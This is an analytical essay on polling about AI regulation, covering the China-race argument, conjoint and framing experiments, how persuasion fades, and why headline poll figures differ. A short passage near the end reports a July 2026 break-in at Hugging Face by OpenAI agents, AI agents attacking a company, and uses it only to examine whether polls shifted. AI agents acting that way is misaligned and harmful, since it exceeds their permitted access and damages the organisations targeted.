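The drawback of AI oversight that American politicians mention most is losing the lead in AI to China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that fear of falling behind has become a powerful argument against regulation, and quotes politicians of both parties describing AI as a race.

The argument about competition with China seems to divide the public more than the prospect of slower development does. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll from September 2026 in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But respondents were split on whether to accept slowing down, and potentially falling behind, to reduce that risk. Trump voters were especially likely to prioritise staying ahead of other countries.

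*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) gives more figures from what appears to be the same survey of over 2,000 adults. Forty-eight percent agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify a pause. Harris voters preferred a pause to continuing to build powerful systems for their potential benefits by 58% to 28%, while Trump voters were almost evenly divided, at 44% to 40%.

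Politico's mention of foreign competition may not explain why its respondents were split when 77% of Quinnipiac's supported stopping or slowing down. The two polls came out in the same month, so events probably don't explain the difference either. But Quinnipiac offered four options, including a moderate one, while Politico seems to have offered a more direct choice. The pollsters also recruited different people. Goddard doesn't give the wording of Politico's question or the size of the split, either of which could change how the result looks.

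Other polls that mention China have found clear majorities for caution. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that about eight in ten voters in a Fox News poll preferred careful development to manage potential risks, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. But each option came with its own justification. The careful one, as Balara describes it, included no warning that the United States might lose its lead, so respondents could choose it and still expect the country to stay ahead.

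In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters about stricter AI rules that could mean ceding the lead to China. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority preferred the stricter rules. More Republicans chose them than opposed them. A March 2025 survey had a similar result when the stated downside was that American companies would become less competitive.

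Swartz's majority and Politico's split may both be accurate. Someone who thinks that American companies could meet stricter rules and keep their lead may also think that slowing down would certainly lose it. In a simple model, a person supports a rule if

$$b > \pi c$$

where $b$ is the benefit they expect from the rule, $c$ is how bad it would be to lose the lead, and $\pi$ is the chance that the rule would cause this. If someone puts the benefit at 10 and the loss at 30, they will support the rule as long as they think the chance is below one in three. A pollster who says that a rule could "potentially" cost the lead leaves $\pi$ to the respondent. People who think the danger remote can then agree to the trade without giving up anything they expect to lose, so the result overstates how much they would sacrifice.

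The size of $c$ is uncertain too. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 43% thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, while 22% thought it not too important or not important at all. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that the public places more importance on leading than Pew found, and that people more familiar with AI place more importance on it. If so, members of Congress who work closely on AI policy may care more about the lead than their voters do.

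When pollsters ask about several goals for AI, competing with China usually ranks near the bottom. Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a similar ranking in a poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations.

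Respondents who rate goals one at a time don't have to choose between them. In the March 2025 survey that Swartz describes, a majority supported stricter rules, and a majority also supported maintaining America's lead and slowing China's development of AI. A politician could truthfully cite either result, but only the question that made voters choose between the two goals shows which one they would give up.

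### An experiment on the arms race

These are all comparisons between polls, but *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of GovAI's report on its pre-ChatGPT survey, describes a randomised experiment on competition with China. Every respondent read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Three randomly chosen groups then each read a different short news article. In the first, a National Security Council official argued for investing heavily to stay ahead. The second quoted Elon Musk warning that the race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war. In the third, the physicist Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning and appealed to common humanity.

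Respondents then rated two statements. One supported more investment in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if it made the arms race worse. The other supported cooperating with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if the United States had to give up some advantages.

The articles had little effect, except that Musk's warning reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. The article about staying ahead, which most resembles today's argument against regulation, made no detectable difference.

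That doesn't mean the argument is harmless to support for regulation. The control group had also just read about an arms race with China, so the experiment can't show what happens when a pollster raises the subject with people who weren't thinking about it. The statements also concerned military investment and cooperation between countries, although the second gave common safety standards as an example of cooperation. Musk and Hawking gave similar warnings with different results, which could be due to the speaker, the appeal to humanity or chance.

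Whether people agreed with one policy barely predicted whether they rejected the other. The correlation between the two ratings was −0.05. It would have been strongly negative if people had seen a strict choice between racing and cooperating. Of those who agreed with cooperation, 29% also agreed with more military investment.

### How a conjoint experiment separates the features

A conjoint experiment varies several features of a proposal at random and at the same time, so it can show how much each one matters, which a question that names one rival or one cost can't do. Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg ran one in December 2025 and published it in July 2026 as *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. Their 14,239 respondents came from online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country.

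Each person compared nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals had three features:

- The purpose was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation.
- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the regulation.
- It would apply at either the national or the international level.

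These features can be combined in $2^3 = 8$ ways. For each pair, respondents chose the proposal they preferred and rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support).

To find the effect of a feature, the researchers calculate how often people chose the proposals that had it. This is the marginal mean,

$$MM_l = E[Y \mid X_k = l]$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the respondent chose the proposal and 0 if not, and $X_k = l$ means that feature $k$ took the value $l$, such as "safety" for the purpose. Because the features were random, safety proposals came from governments and applied internationally about as often as innovation proposals did. The difference between their marginal means therefore comes from the purpose. Researchers call it the average marginal component effect.

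Aiming for safety instead of innovation made a proposal 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen. Governments had an advantage of only about 3 points over firms, and international rules had an advantage of about 3 points over national ones.

A 12-point difference implies that people chose about 56% of safety proposals and 44% of innovation proposals. That understates the preference in a direct contest, because in about 43% of the pairs both proposals had the same purpose. In those pairs respondents always chose one proposal and rejected the other, which fixes the marginal mean at 50% whatever they think about safety. If $p$ is how often the safety proposal won when the purposes differed, then

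$$0.43 \times 0.50 + 0.57\,p = 0.56$$

and $p$ is about 0.61. So safety beat innovation roughly six times out of ten.

It doesn't follow that six in ten people prefer safety, because a conjoint gives more influence to people who care intensely about a feature. Imagine that a quarter of respondents always pick the safety proposal. The rest slightly prefer innovation, but let it decide only when the two proposals agree on everything else, which happens in a quarter of the contests between safety and innovation. In the other contests they go by the remaining features, and end up with the safety proposal half the time. They therefore choose safety in $0.75 \times 0.5 = 37.5\%$ of contests, and the overall figure is

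$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.375 \approx 0.53$$

Safety would win most contests even though three-quarters of the people preferred innovation. Nothing in the study suggests a split that extreme, but the average alone can't rule it out.

The ratings again show that people can support something they wouldn't choose. Even the less popular features, such as innovation as the purpose, had average ratings above the midpoint of 4. A poll that asked only about an innovation-led rule would have found public support for it, and a government might then have adopted the version that people liked less.

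Respondents also favored the first proposal in each pair, choosing it 55.8% of the time, whatever it contained. This didn't distort the conjoint results, because random assignment placed each feature in both positions equally often. But an ordinary poll that always lists the same option first could overstate support for that option by several points.

Preferences also differed between countries. Safety had the advantage in all of them, most strongly in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, although the difference in China was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). People in the United Kingdom, Germany, the United States and China preferred rules developed by governments, Brazilians slightly preferred rules developed by technology firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Chinese respondents preferred national to international regulation, Americans had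 no clear preference, and people in the other five countries preferred international regulation.

Lundgren and Tallberg connect these exceptions to China and the United States being the leading AI powers, since citizens of a country that is ahead may see more to lose from shared rules. This explanation is plausible, but seven countries are too few to separate the effect of competition over AI from the effects of other differences between these two countries and the rest.

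The smaller effects are also less certain than the 12-point one. Respondents judged proposals for the workplace, policing and warfare in random order. Compared with the first set, their preference for government over firms was 4.0 points stronger in the second and 2.9 points stronger in the third. Since the average over all three was only about 3 points, respondents must have had almost no preference at the start. They may have developed one by thinking about the question, or by seeing the same contrast repeatedly. The preference for safety didn't change significantly between the sets.

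Lundgren and Tallberg also compared people who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job with people who had none of these. The advantage of safety over innovation was 8.5 points smaller in the first group. Legislators and their advisers mostly belong to that group, so they may underestimate how much the public favours safety. But the comparison was exploratory, and status was not assigned at random.

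The main gap for the argument about costs is that respondents weren't told what any proposal would cost or how it would affect the race with China. They read about the benefits and risks of AI before each set, so "innovation" meant something to them, but some may have chosen safety on the assumption that innovation would continue anyway.

Researchers could fill this gap by adding a fourth feature, such as the number of years by which a rule would shorten America's lead. Suppose that aiming for safety still raised the chance of being chosen by 12 points and that each lost year lowered it by 6. The rate of exchange would be

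$$\frac{\beta_{\text{safety}}}{|\beta_{\text{year}}|} = \frac{12}{6} = 2$$

so a safety rule that cost two years of the lead would be about as popular as an innovation rule that cost none. The same calculation works for monthly electricity bills or for jobs. Respondents would still have to believe the figures, and a voter who doubts that safety rules would help China at all may ignore the years altogether.

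## How long the shifts last and how they fare against opposing messages

In most experiments on AI opinion, researchers paid people to read one message and asked for their views minutes later, before they could hear opposing arguments. A campaign for a licensing law faces harder conditions. Voters choose what they read, so many never read the campaign's message. They also hear from opponents and forget what they have read.

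Suppose an article raises support for a rule by 6 points among its readers, a fifth of voters read it, and half the effect is left when the legislature votes a month later. Support among all voters is then higher by

$$0.2 \times 6 \times 0.5 = 0.6$$

points, before any opponent has replied.

### Messages that compete

The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman ran the best-known experiments on competing frames. In 2007 they published tests on two issues, a proposal to limit urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally. For urban growth, they first identified which arguments people found strong, such as preserving open space or the cost to the economy, and which they found weak. Participants then read different combinations of arguments for and against.

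When two strong arguments opposed each other, their effects largely cancelled out. A strong argument outweighed a weak one, even when participants read the weak one more often. Competition therefore reduced framing effects without eliminating them. But participants read all the arguments in one sitting, which rarely happens in a political campaign.

When Chong and Druckman's 2010 experiments separated opposing messages by days or weeks, most people gave more weight to the latest message because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who evaluated each message carefully as they read it tended instead to keep their first opinion. In *Counter-Framing Effects*, Chong and Druckman likewise found that people motivated to form strong opinions early tended to defend them against later frames.

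Letting people choose their own reading may also favour the first message. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) objected that most framing research looks at a single point in time. In their experiment on health care policy, some participants could choose what to read between the first message and the last. Those participants stuck to the first message and rejected later ones, apparently because they looked for information that agreed with it.

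These results suggest that, for AI, timing matters most among voters who pay little attention. Among them, an industry advertisement in the week before a vote could outweigh a safety campaign that ended a month earlier. Voters who had followed the issue since the safety campaign would be harder to sway.

### What remains after a delay

In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) directly measured how shifts in opinion fade over time. They recruited 3,571 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave each person one of five real opinion articles or none. All five articles took libertarian positions on subjects such as a flat tax and health care for veterans. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that employed two of the researchers, paid the participants.

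The articles moved opinion on their own subjects by between 0.43 and 0.92 points on seven-point scales. Coppock and colleagues repeated the questions after 10 and 30 days without showing the articles again. About half of each effect remained after 10 days, and it declined little further by day 30. In Ekins's example, the article on veterans raised agreement with its position by 28 percentage points at first, and this effect fell to 14 points after a month.

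Steady forgetting would produce a different pattern. If an effect halved every 10 days, only an eighth of it would be left after 30. Perhaps the articles left some readers with a lasting change of mind and others with an impression that soon faded. The observed pattern surprised Coppock and colleagues, who called for more research on it.

Only 69% of participants answered the last survey, which could have distorted the result. But the response rate didn't differ detectably between the groups, which makes it less likely that dropouts produced the result.

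Much less of the shift remains after a longer period. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had British participants discuss policy issues in writing with an AI system or a human persuader, such as a champion debater or a professional canvasser. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. Of the participants, 2,782 rated their views again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation.

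| Persuader | Effect at once | Effect after 5 to 10 months | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 12.9 points | 1.9 points (interval 0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
| Human | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (interval −1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |

The interval for human persuaders reaches 1.9 points, about a quarter of their original effect, so some of their influence may have lasted. But most of the conversations' effect was gone within a year, even though they had a median length of 14 minutes and were far more intensive than a headline or a metaphor. In a separate experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI system also raised more money for charity than canvassers did, but neither detectably affected a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

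The two studies differ in country, issue and type of message, so they should not be joined into one curve. *How long do news framing effects last?* (2016), a systematic review, found that most studies report effects that outlast the first exposure, but that durability depends heavily on whether people also see competing frames. The op-ed experiment did not include a planned reply, so its 50% figure may be too high for a subject on which both sides are campaigning.

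### Small effects that add up

Experiments that test a single message may miss effects that build up over time. Someone who reads about AI every week for two years sees about a hundred messages, and a shift too small to detect after one message could become large. Lecheler and Keer note that framing experiments have been criticized for neglecting this accumulation.

Whether small effects add up depends on how they decay. Let each message move opinion by $e$, and let a share $r$ of the accumulated effect survive until the next message. After $n$ messages the total is

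$$e\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{n-1}) = e\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

which can never exceed $e/(1-r)$. If a monthly message moves opinion by 2 points and half the total fades each month, a year of messages produces a shift of about 4 points, and further years add almost nothing.

Suppose instead that half of each message's effect fades within the month and the other half is permanent, as the op-ed results might suggest. Just after the twelfth message, the shift is $2 + 11 \times 1 = 13$ points. Both patterns leave half the effect of a single message after a month, so one follow-up survey at that point can't distinguish them. The ten-month results are evidence against a permanent half, at least for conversations about British policy.

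Both calculations also assume that the twelfth message works as well as the first. That is doubtful if messages work by informing people, because a reader can learn the same fact only once. Chong and Druckman's finding that repetition mattered less than strength also casts doubt on the assumption, although their participants saw the repeated arguments within minutes of each other. And if opponents reach the same people equally often with equally strong messages, there may be no net shift to accumulate.

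To test whether the effects of repeated messages accumulate, researchers could randomly assign people to get no message, one message or eight messages over two months, and send half of each group opposing messages as well. They would then measure support for a named rule a month after the last message. If eight messages did no better than one, accumulation would be an unlikely explanation for long-term changes in opinion. Detecting a 3-point difference between any two of the six resulting groups would take about 1,500 people per group at the end, if each person's earlier answer correlates at 0.8 with their later one. If 69% stay to the end, the study must start with roughly 13,000 people.

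*Conceptualizing long-term media effects on societal beliefs* (2021), a review of communication research, found that studies following people over time were fairly common, but few focused on long-term influence.

Opinion trackers can't fill the gap. *Support for AI Development* found that Americans' average support for further AI development fell over the period it covered. Accumulated warnings could have caused the decline, but so could people's experience of AI or real events. The tracker surveys 11 people a day, so it can reliably detect month-to-month shifts only if they are about 0.22 standard deviations or larger. It would therefore miss the effect of most news stories.

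### Follow-ups and replies in AI research

It is hard to find a published experiment that gave people a message about AI oversight and then measured their support for a named rule again days or weeks later. Hou and colleagues tested human-like language in a single session, and Hoes and Gilardi tested extinction headlines the same way. SciTechDaily reported that awareness of present threats "persists" when people read apocalyptic warnings, but the word here means that the warnings didn't displace that awareness, not that it was measured again later.

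There is slightly more evidence on opposing messages, all of it from studies in which people saw the messages together. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, a pessimistic speech raised demand for political intervention by 6.7 points and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. A balanced speech raised it by 4.0 points, compared with the roughly 2 points expected if the two sets of arguments had averaged out. The pessimistic half may therefore have counted for more, though with groups of equal size chance could just about explain the difference.

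The Program for Public Consultation (2025), a research group at the University of Maryland, gives respondents more of the debate than most pollsters do. Its questionnaire explained, for example, that some experts consider long-term worries about AI exaggerated. The group asked 1,202 US adults about requiring AI programs to pass a government test before they are used for decisions in areas such as hiring and health care. Between 59% and 69% found the arguments against such rules convincing, including the argument that caution would hurt innovation. The group still concluded that the public was more wary of unconstrained AI than of government regulation.

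People can find an argument convincing without changing their minds. To measure how much industry's arguments reduce support for oversight, researchers would have to withhold them from a random part of the sample.

Industry could also reply that rules would help China. In Engagious's dial tests, some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China if the United States regulated itself. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement, so proposing one may answer the objection. But nobody has tested the objection and this reply in an experiment with a control group.

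### The survey at Harvard

The Harvard audience whose estimates of existential risk rose heard Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, speak on 11 March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky on the danger of superhuman AI. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the results of surveys Kestin and Soares gave the audience before and after the event.

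Of about 180 people who attended, 89 completed both surveys and could have their answers matched. They chose among seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The 20-point rise in the median exaggerates the change, because the median can only move from the midpoint of one range to the midpoint of another. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Estimates went up for 29 people, down for 6 and stayed the same for 54.

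The survey does establish that these people's answers tended to move up. Of the 35 people who changed their answers, 29 went up. If they had been equally likely to go up or down, at least that many would have gone up about once in 17,000 times. Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 against chance, but that figure compares chance with the proportion of upward shifts that best fits the data, which nobody could have specified in advance. A Bayes factor that treats every proportion as equally likely beforehand is about 590, which is still strong evidence.

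Other explanations are more worrying than chance. People who have just spent an hour with a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. Also, forty people answered only the first survey, and if 23 of them had lowered their estimates, the falls would have equalled the rises.

The link with familiarity is more informative. Mean estimates rose by 12 points among the 15 people who said they had known a little about the subject and by 3 points among the 32 who said they had known a great deal, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs. The more familiar attendees hadn't started with detectably higher estimates, so their smaller rise probably wasn't due to a lack of room to go higher. The pattern is consistent with newcomers having learned something. However, Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, when an hour of new arguments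 might have led some people to rate their earlier knowledge lower.

The audience was also far from typical. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 YouGov poll. The survey didn't ask about any specific rule, and nobody contacted the audience again. Organisers of a similar event with more applicants than seats could allocate the seats by lottery and survey all the applicants a month later. Those who missed out would be a control group, though the result would still apply only to people who wanted to attend.

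### Experiments from before chatbots

GovAI's survey, Bingaman and colleagues' test of hopeful and frightening sentences, and most or all of the FrameWorks Institute's data predate the wide use of chatbots. The effects may well be smaller now, because a warning that was news in 2020 may be familiar today, and people with settled opinions tend to defend them.

The op-ed experiment gives some idea of how much prior knowledge might matter. Coppock and colleagues repeated it with 2,181 journalists, congressional staff and other professionals in politics and policy. *Errata on Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)* puts the average immediate effect at 0.28 standard deviations for the professionals and 0.52 for the online workers. The online workers' average rises to 0.58 without an article on climate change that the professionals didn't see. The articles were therefore about half as effective with people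 who knew the issues well, though the two groups also differed in age, education and party loyalty.

Using a chatbot may not settle a person's opinion of AI rules. In a field experiment with more than 1,500 American online workers, some were randomly assigned to an algorithm that hired them and gave them tasks. Over three rounds of surveys, this had no detectable effect on their support for using AI in public policy. If direct experience changes policy views so little, it may also leave people open to persuasion.

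Some messages may even work better now. For example, someone who has caught a chatbot making things up will more easily believe that AI could deceive its users. Repeating Bingaman and colleagues' 2020 experiment with the same sentences and questions would be a cheap way to find out how much has changed.

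## How much headline results differ between polls

Newspapers and politicians usually cite a poll by its headline result, a single percentage. In eight American polls from June to October 2026, the share of respondents who favored AI oversight ranged from 64% to 86%, and in a ninth, respondents were split. The polls differ in wording, sample, sponsor and date all at once.

Some pollsters asked about regulation in general. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* covers a poll in which voters chose between government regulation and the free market. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) describes a University of Southern California survey about whether the government was doing too little. Other pollsters asked about a specific institution or goal. *Poll: Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (McClellan,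 2026) reports on a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll about a bipartisan agency. *Trump and AI* (2026), a results page with no named sponsor, includes a choice between safety and innovation.

| Poll | Interviews | Sample | Question or choice | For oversight | Against | Neither or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June | 1,007 likely voters, web panels | Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
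| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 adults, probability panel | Government has done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI | 68% | 8% | 23% |
| *Trump and AI* | 15–16 September | 1,007 likely voters, web panels | Prioritise safety or innovation | 76% | 12% | 11% |
| Rasmussen Reports, self-funded | 16–17 and 20 September | 1,074 likely voters, phone and online | Government needs to regulate AI, or to stay out of the way | 64% | 26% | 10% |
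| Politico, in Goddard | Published in September | Americans | Accept slowing down and potentially falling behind, to reduce the risk | Split | Split | – |
| Quinnipiac University | Published 30 September | Adults | Independent safety standards, even if they slow AI down | 86% | 9% | 5% |
| Harvard CAPS/Harris, in McClellan | Published 2 October | Voters | Regulation by a bipartisan government agency | 74% | – | – |
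| Navigator Research | Early October | Americans | More or less regulation | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| USC, in Agsten and Bruine de Bruin | October | 2,980 adults, nationally representative panel | Government is doing too little to regulate AI | 76% | – | – |

### A steady majority

Every percentage the table gives for oversight is a majority, and no more than 26% took the other side. The Center Square's *Poll: Americans say 'too little' AI regulations* (2026) describes a June poll that also leaned toward oversight.

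The level of opposition to regulation depends on which other answers people could choose. Only 8% told Annenberg that the government had done too much, and 12% told Navigator that they wanted less regulation, but 26% of voters in Rasmussen's poll preferred to leave AI to the free market. Many of those voters may be content with things as they are. In Annenberg's survey, another 22% thought the government had done about the right amount, so 30% didn't want it to do more.

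Majorities vary more between polls when the question is what AI will do. In September, Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, while 34% expected more good and 13% had no opinion. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports on a survey that also let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. In that survey, 52% chose equal amounts, 39% chose more harm and 9% chose more good. A news editor could therefore write either that most Americans expect AI to do more harm than good or that most think it does equal amounts of both.

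If the two samples held the same views, Gallup's middle option drew 14 points from the "harm" side, 25 from the "good" side and 13 from people without an opinion. That would mean people hold favourable views of AI less firmly than unfavourable ones. But Gallup asked about AI in general, and people may think AI is more useful in their own lives than to society.

### Similar questions, different figures

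Pollsters can get different results from questions that sound alike. In March 2026, Quinnipiac found that 74% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. In Annenberg's survey from February and March, 65% said "too little". Chance alone would rarely produce a 9-point gap between samples of this size.

Quinnipiac's respondents mostly said that the government was or was not doing enough, while Annenberg's could also say "about the right amount". That option may have sounded moderate to people who mildly preferred more regulation. Quinnipiac's interviewers phoned randomly dialled numbers, and 13% of the people they reached gave no opinion, compared with 1% who were unsure in Annenberg's online survey.

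Two September polls found different levels of concern about the pace of AI development. AP-NORC (2026) interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, and 64% thought AI was developing too fast. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a poll of 1,502 registered voters in which half thought it was moving too fast. The lower figure appeared on 16 September, and the Associated Press published the higher one on 8 October. The gap does not by itself show that alarm surged between those dates, because the pollsters interviewed different populations a few weeks apart at most.

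Results on who should regulate AI vary even more. According to the Harvard CAPS/Harris headline, three-quarters of voters want a bipartisan agency. When Navigator asked people to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, only 33% picked a new federal agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration. Independent experts came first with 48%, and 17% trusted none of the bodies listed. Someone can support an agency when a pollster proposes one and still trust other regulators more.

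People can also demand action from a government they distrust. In the USC survey, 76% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, and 59% distrusted the national government on data centres, so at least $76 + 59 - 100 = 35\%$ held both views. A large part of the 76% therefore does not reflect confidence in federal regulators.

### The gap between the parties

Most Republicans as well as most Democrats favoured oversight in the polls that published results by party, but the distance between them varied. The next table adds an AI Policy Institute result on a formal government review of advanced models before release, which comes from the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*

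| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little (Annenberg) | 80% | 58% | 22 points |
| Government is doing too little (USC) | 86% | 68% | 18 points |
| More regulation (Navigator) | 74% | 61% | 13 points |
| Formal review before release (AI Policy Institute) | 76% | 64% | 12 points |
| Safety before innovation (*Trump and AI*) | 80% | 73% | 7 points |
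| Disapprove of Trump's handling of AI policy (*Trump and AI*) | 86% | 18% | 68 points |

In the first two questions, respondents judge what the government has done, and the current president is a Republican. Some Democrats may say "too little" partly because they disapprove of him, and some Republicans may avoid that answer out of loyalty. A question about safety and innovation gives respondents less reason to think about the president. If this explanation is right, the gap on "too little" should shrink or reverse under a Democratic president.

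The gaps are imprecise because each compares two subgroups of a sample. Annenberg's gap has a margin of error of about plus or minus 7 points. The 7-point gap on safety has a margin of about 8 points if that poll included about 350 people from each party, so the true gap could be zero. Still, the two gaps differ by more than chance would easily explain.

### Panels, weights and careless answers

Members of opt-in panels may spend more time online than other people and use AI more. For the question of whether the government does too little, that particular difference matters less than one might fear. In Annenberg's summer survey, 34% of adults were heavy AI users, and 63% of them said "too little", compared with about 70% of everyone else. A panel in which 54% were heavy users would understate the result by

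$$0.20 \times (70 - 63) = 1.4$$

points. The panel's members could still differ from the public in ways that nobody measured.

Pollsters try to correct such differences by weighting. *Survey of U.S. Likely Voters* (Cluverius and Castro-Cornejo, 2026) describes how this was done in an October election poll. YouGov interviewed 1,045 people and kept the 1,000 who best matched a model of the electorate. It then weighted them by traits such as age, race, education, home ownership and their vote in 2024, and gave slightly more weight to people who seemed likely to vote. The adjusted margin of error is 3.84 points, the same as for about 650 equally weighted people.

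Weighting works poorly for small groups. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), which break down its June results, include 55 Hispanic respondents among 1,007. The margin of error for 55 people is about 13 points without weights, and about 18 if weighting reduces precision as much for this group as for the whole sample. These results would be weak evidence for a headline about what Hispanic voters think of AI.

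Some panel members also click through a survey without reading it. If a share $c$ of respondents choose at random among $k$ options, and a share $p$ of the others hold some view, the poll will report

$$(1-c)\,p + \frac{c}{k}$$

as the share with that view. Suppose that a tenth of the sample answered at random when the AI Policy Institute offered mandatory standards, no regulation or "not sure". The reported 78% and 8% would then correspond to 83% and 5% among people who read the question. Random answers make a lopsided result look closer than it is, and they inflate small minorities most. The institute also weighted respondents by whether they had passed attention checks, which should reduce the problem.

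### What sponsors choose

A sponsor can influence a poll's headline without biasing any question, by choosing what to ask and which answers to release. The AI Policy Institute published the results of all eight of its questions on federal oversight, but a sponsor that wanted a high figure could have released only the 78%, and an opponent of regulation could have released only the 59%.

*Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026), from the Program for Public Consultation, covers fourteen topics, including AI, and finds that most of the policies had bipartisan agreement in every battleground surveyed. The Program says it picked nearly all the questions because both parties had supported those policies in its earlier national surveys. The new surveys can show that the agreement extends to battleground areas, but not how common such agreement is across AI policy as a whole, because the researchers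 left out the proposals that had divided the parties.

Sponsors sometimes publish unwelcome results. The poll in Gold's article was for a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, a New York politician whose campaign for Congress the AI industry had fought. AI came last among the 13 issues that voters said they cared about, which is probably not the result the organisation wanted.

Rasmussen, which pays for its own polls with revenue from subscriptions, sponsorships and advertising, found 64% support for regulating AI, close to Navigator's 66% and Annenberg's 68%. Who paid for the poll seems to have mattered little on this general question. Sponsors can influence results more when they choose a specific rule to ask about and what to weigh it against.

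### Following one pollster over time

Comparing a pollster with itself removes many of these differences. Let $\theta_t$ be public opinion at time $t$, and $h_j$ the amount by which pollster $j$'s wording and methods usually raise or lower its result. The published figure is then

$$y_{jt} = \theta_t + h_j + e_{jt}$$

where $e_{jt}$ is chance. If the pollster repeats the question in the same way, $h_j$ drops out when we subtract the earlier result from the later one. In GovAI's review of AI opinion research, Dreksler and colleagues nonetheless found few high-quality tracking studies, and little use of validated measures, which are questions that researchers have tested to make sure they capture the intended attitude.

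All four available poll series rose a little. In Navigator's polls, support for more regulation rose from 60% to 66% between December 2025 and October 2026. In Rasmussen's, support for government regulation rose from 61% to 64% between March and September. The share who told Quinnipiac that the government wasn't doing enough rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. In Annenberg's surveys, the share answering "too little" rose by 2.5 points (interval −2.1 to 7.2) between the spring and summer of 2026. Any one of the smaller changes could be due to chance, but it's unlikely that all four changes are.

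The USC survey's result was 8 points higher than Annenberg's from the summer, on nearly the same question. At the rate results have changed in these polling series, the three months between the surveys would account for only a couple of those points. The rest may come from the USC survey's wording, its panel or the surrounding questions, which were written for a podcast called *Electric Futures: AI, Data Centers, and Trust*.

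There is less evidence from outside the United States. A review by Dreksler and colleagues, which concentrates on North America and Europe, found that people there generally support careful management and regulation of AI but have only low to middling trust in technology companies to govern themselves. British and American respondents may both be more concerned than optimistic about AI, while people in China and India are often more positive. Dreksler and colleagues warn against applying their findings elsewhere, and Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment in seven countries supports that caution, because the preferred regulator differed from country to country.

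### Before and after the Hugging Face break-in

One might expect the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents in July 2026 to have darkened people's view of AI, but Quinnipiac's results barely changed:

| AI in people's day-to-day lives | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| More good than harm | 38% | 34% | 34% |
| No opinion | 18% | 11% | 13% |

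The question can detect changes in opinion, since the share expecting more harm had risen by 11 points in the year before. Some of that rise came from people who previously had no opinion, but the share also rose among those with an opinion, from 54% to 62%. In September, the share among those with an opinion was 61%.

The break-in may have had a small effect that the polls missed. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If September's was similar, the change of −2 points has an interval from about −7 to 3, which includes a small rise. We should expect only a small rise if few people noticed the break-in, and most participants in Engagious's August groups had not heard of it. If a quarter of adults had heard of it, and 10% of those switched to expecting more harm, the national figure would go up by 2.5 points.

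We also don't know what the September figure would have been without the break-in. People had six months of other news and personal experience with AI between the two polls, and some of it may have pushed opinion the other way. An effect in July could also have faded by late September, as about half the effect of the op-eds in Coppock and colleagues' experiment did within ten days. And the poll question may be the wrong one for detecting an effect, because a person can be shocked that AI agents attacked a company and still find AI helpful for writing emails.

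Individual answers can change a lot even when the total doesn't. Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 people in spring and again in summer, and the share expecting AI to affect the country badly hardly changed. Yet the correlation between people's first and second answers on that subject was only 0.64. Some of the difference is ordinary survey noise, but some people probably became more worried while others became less so.

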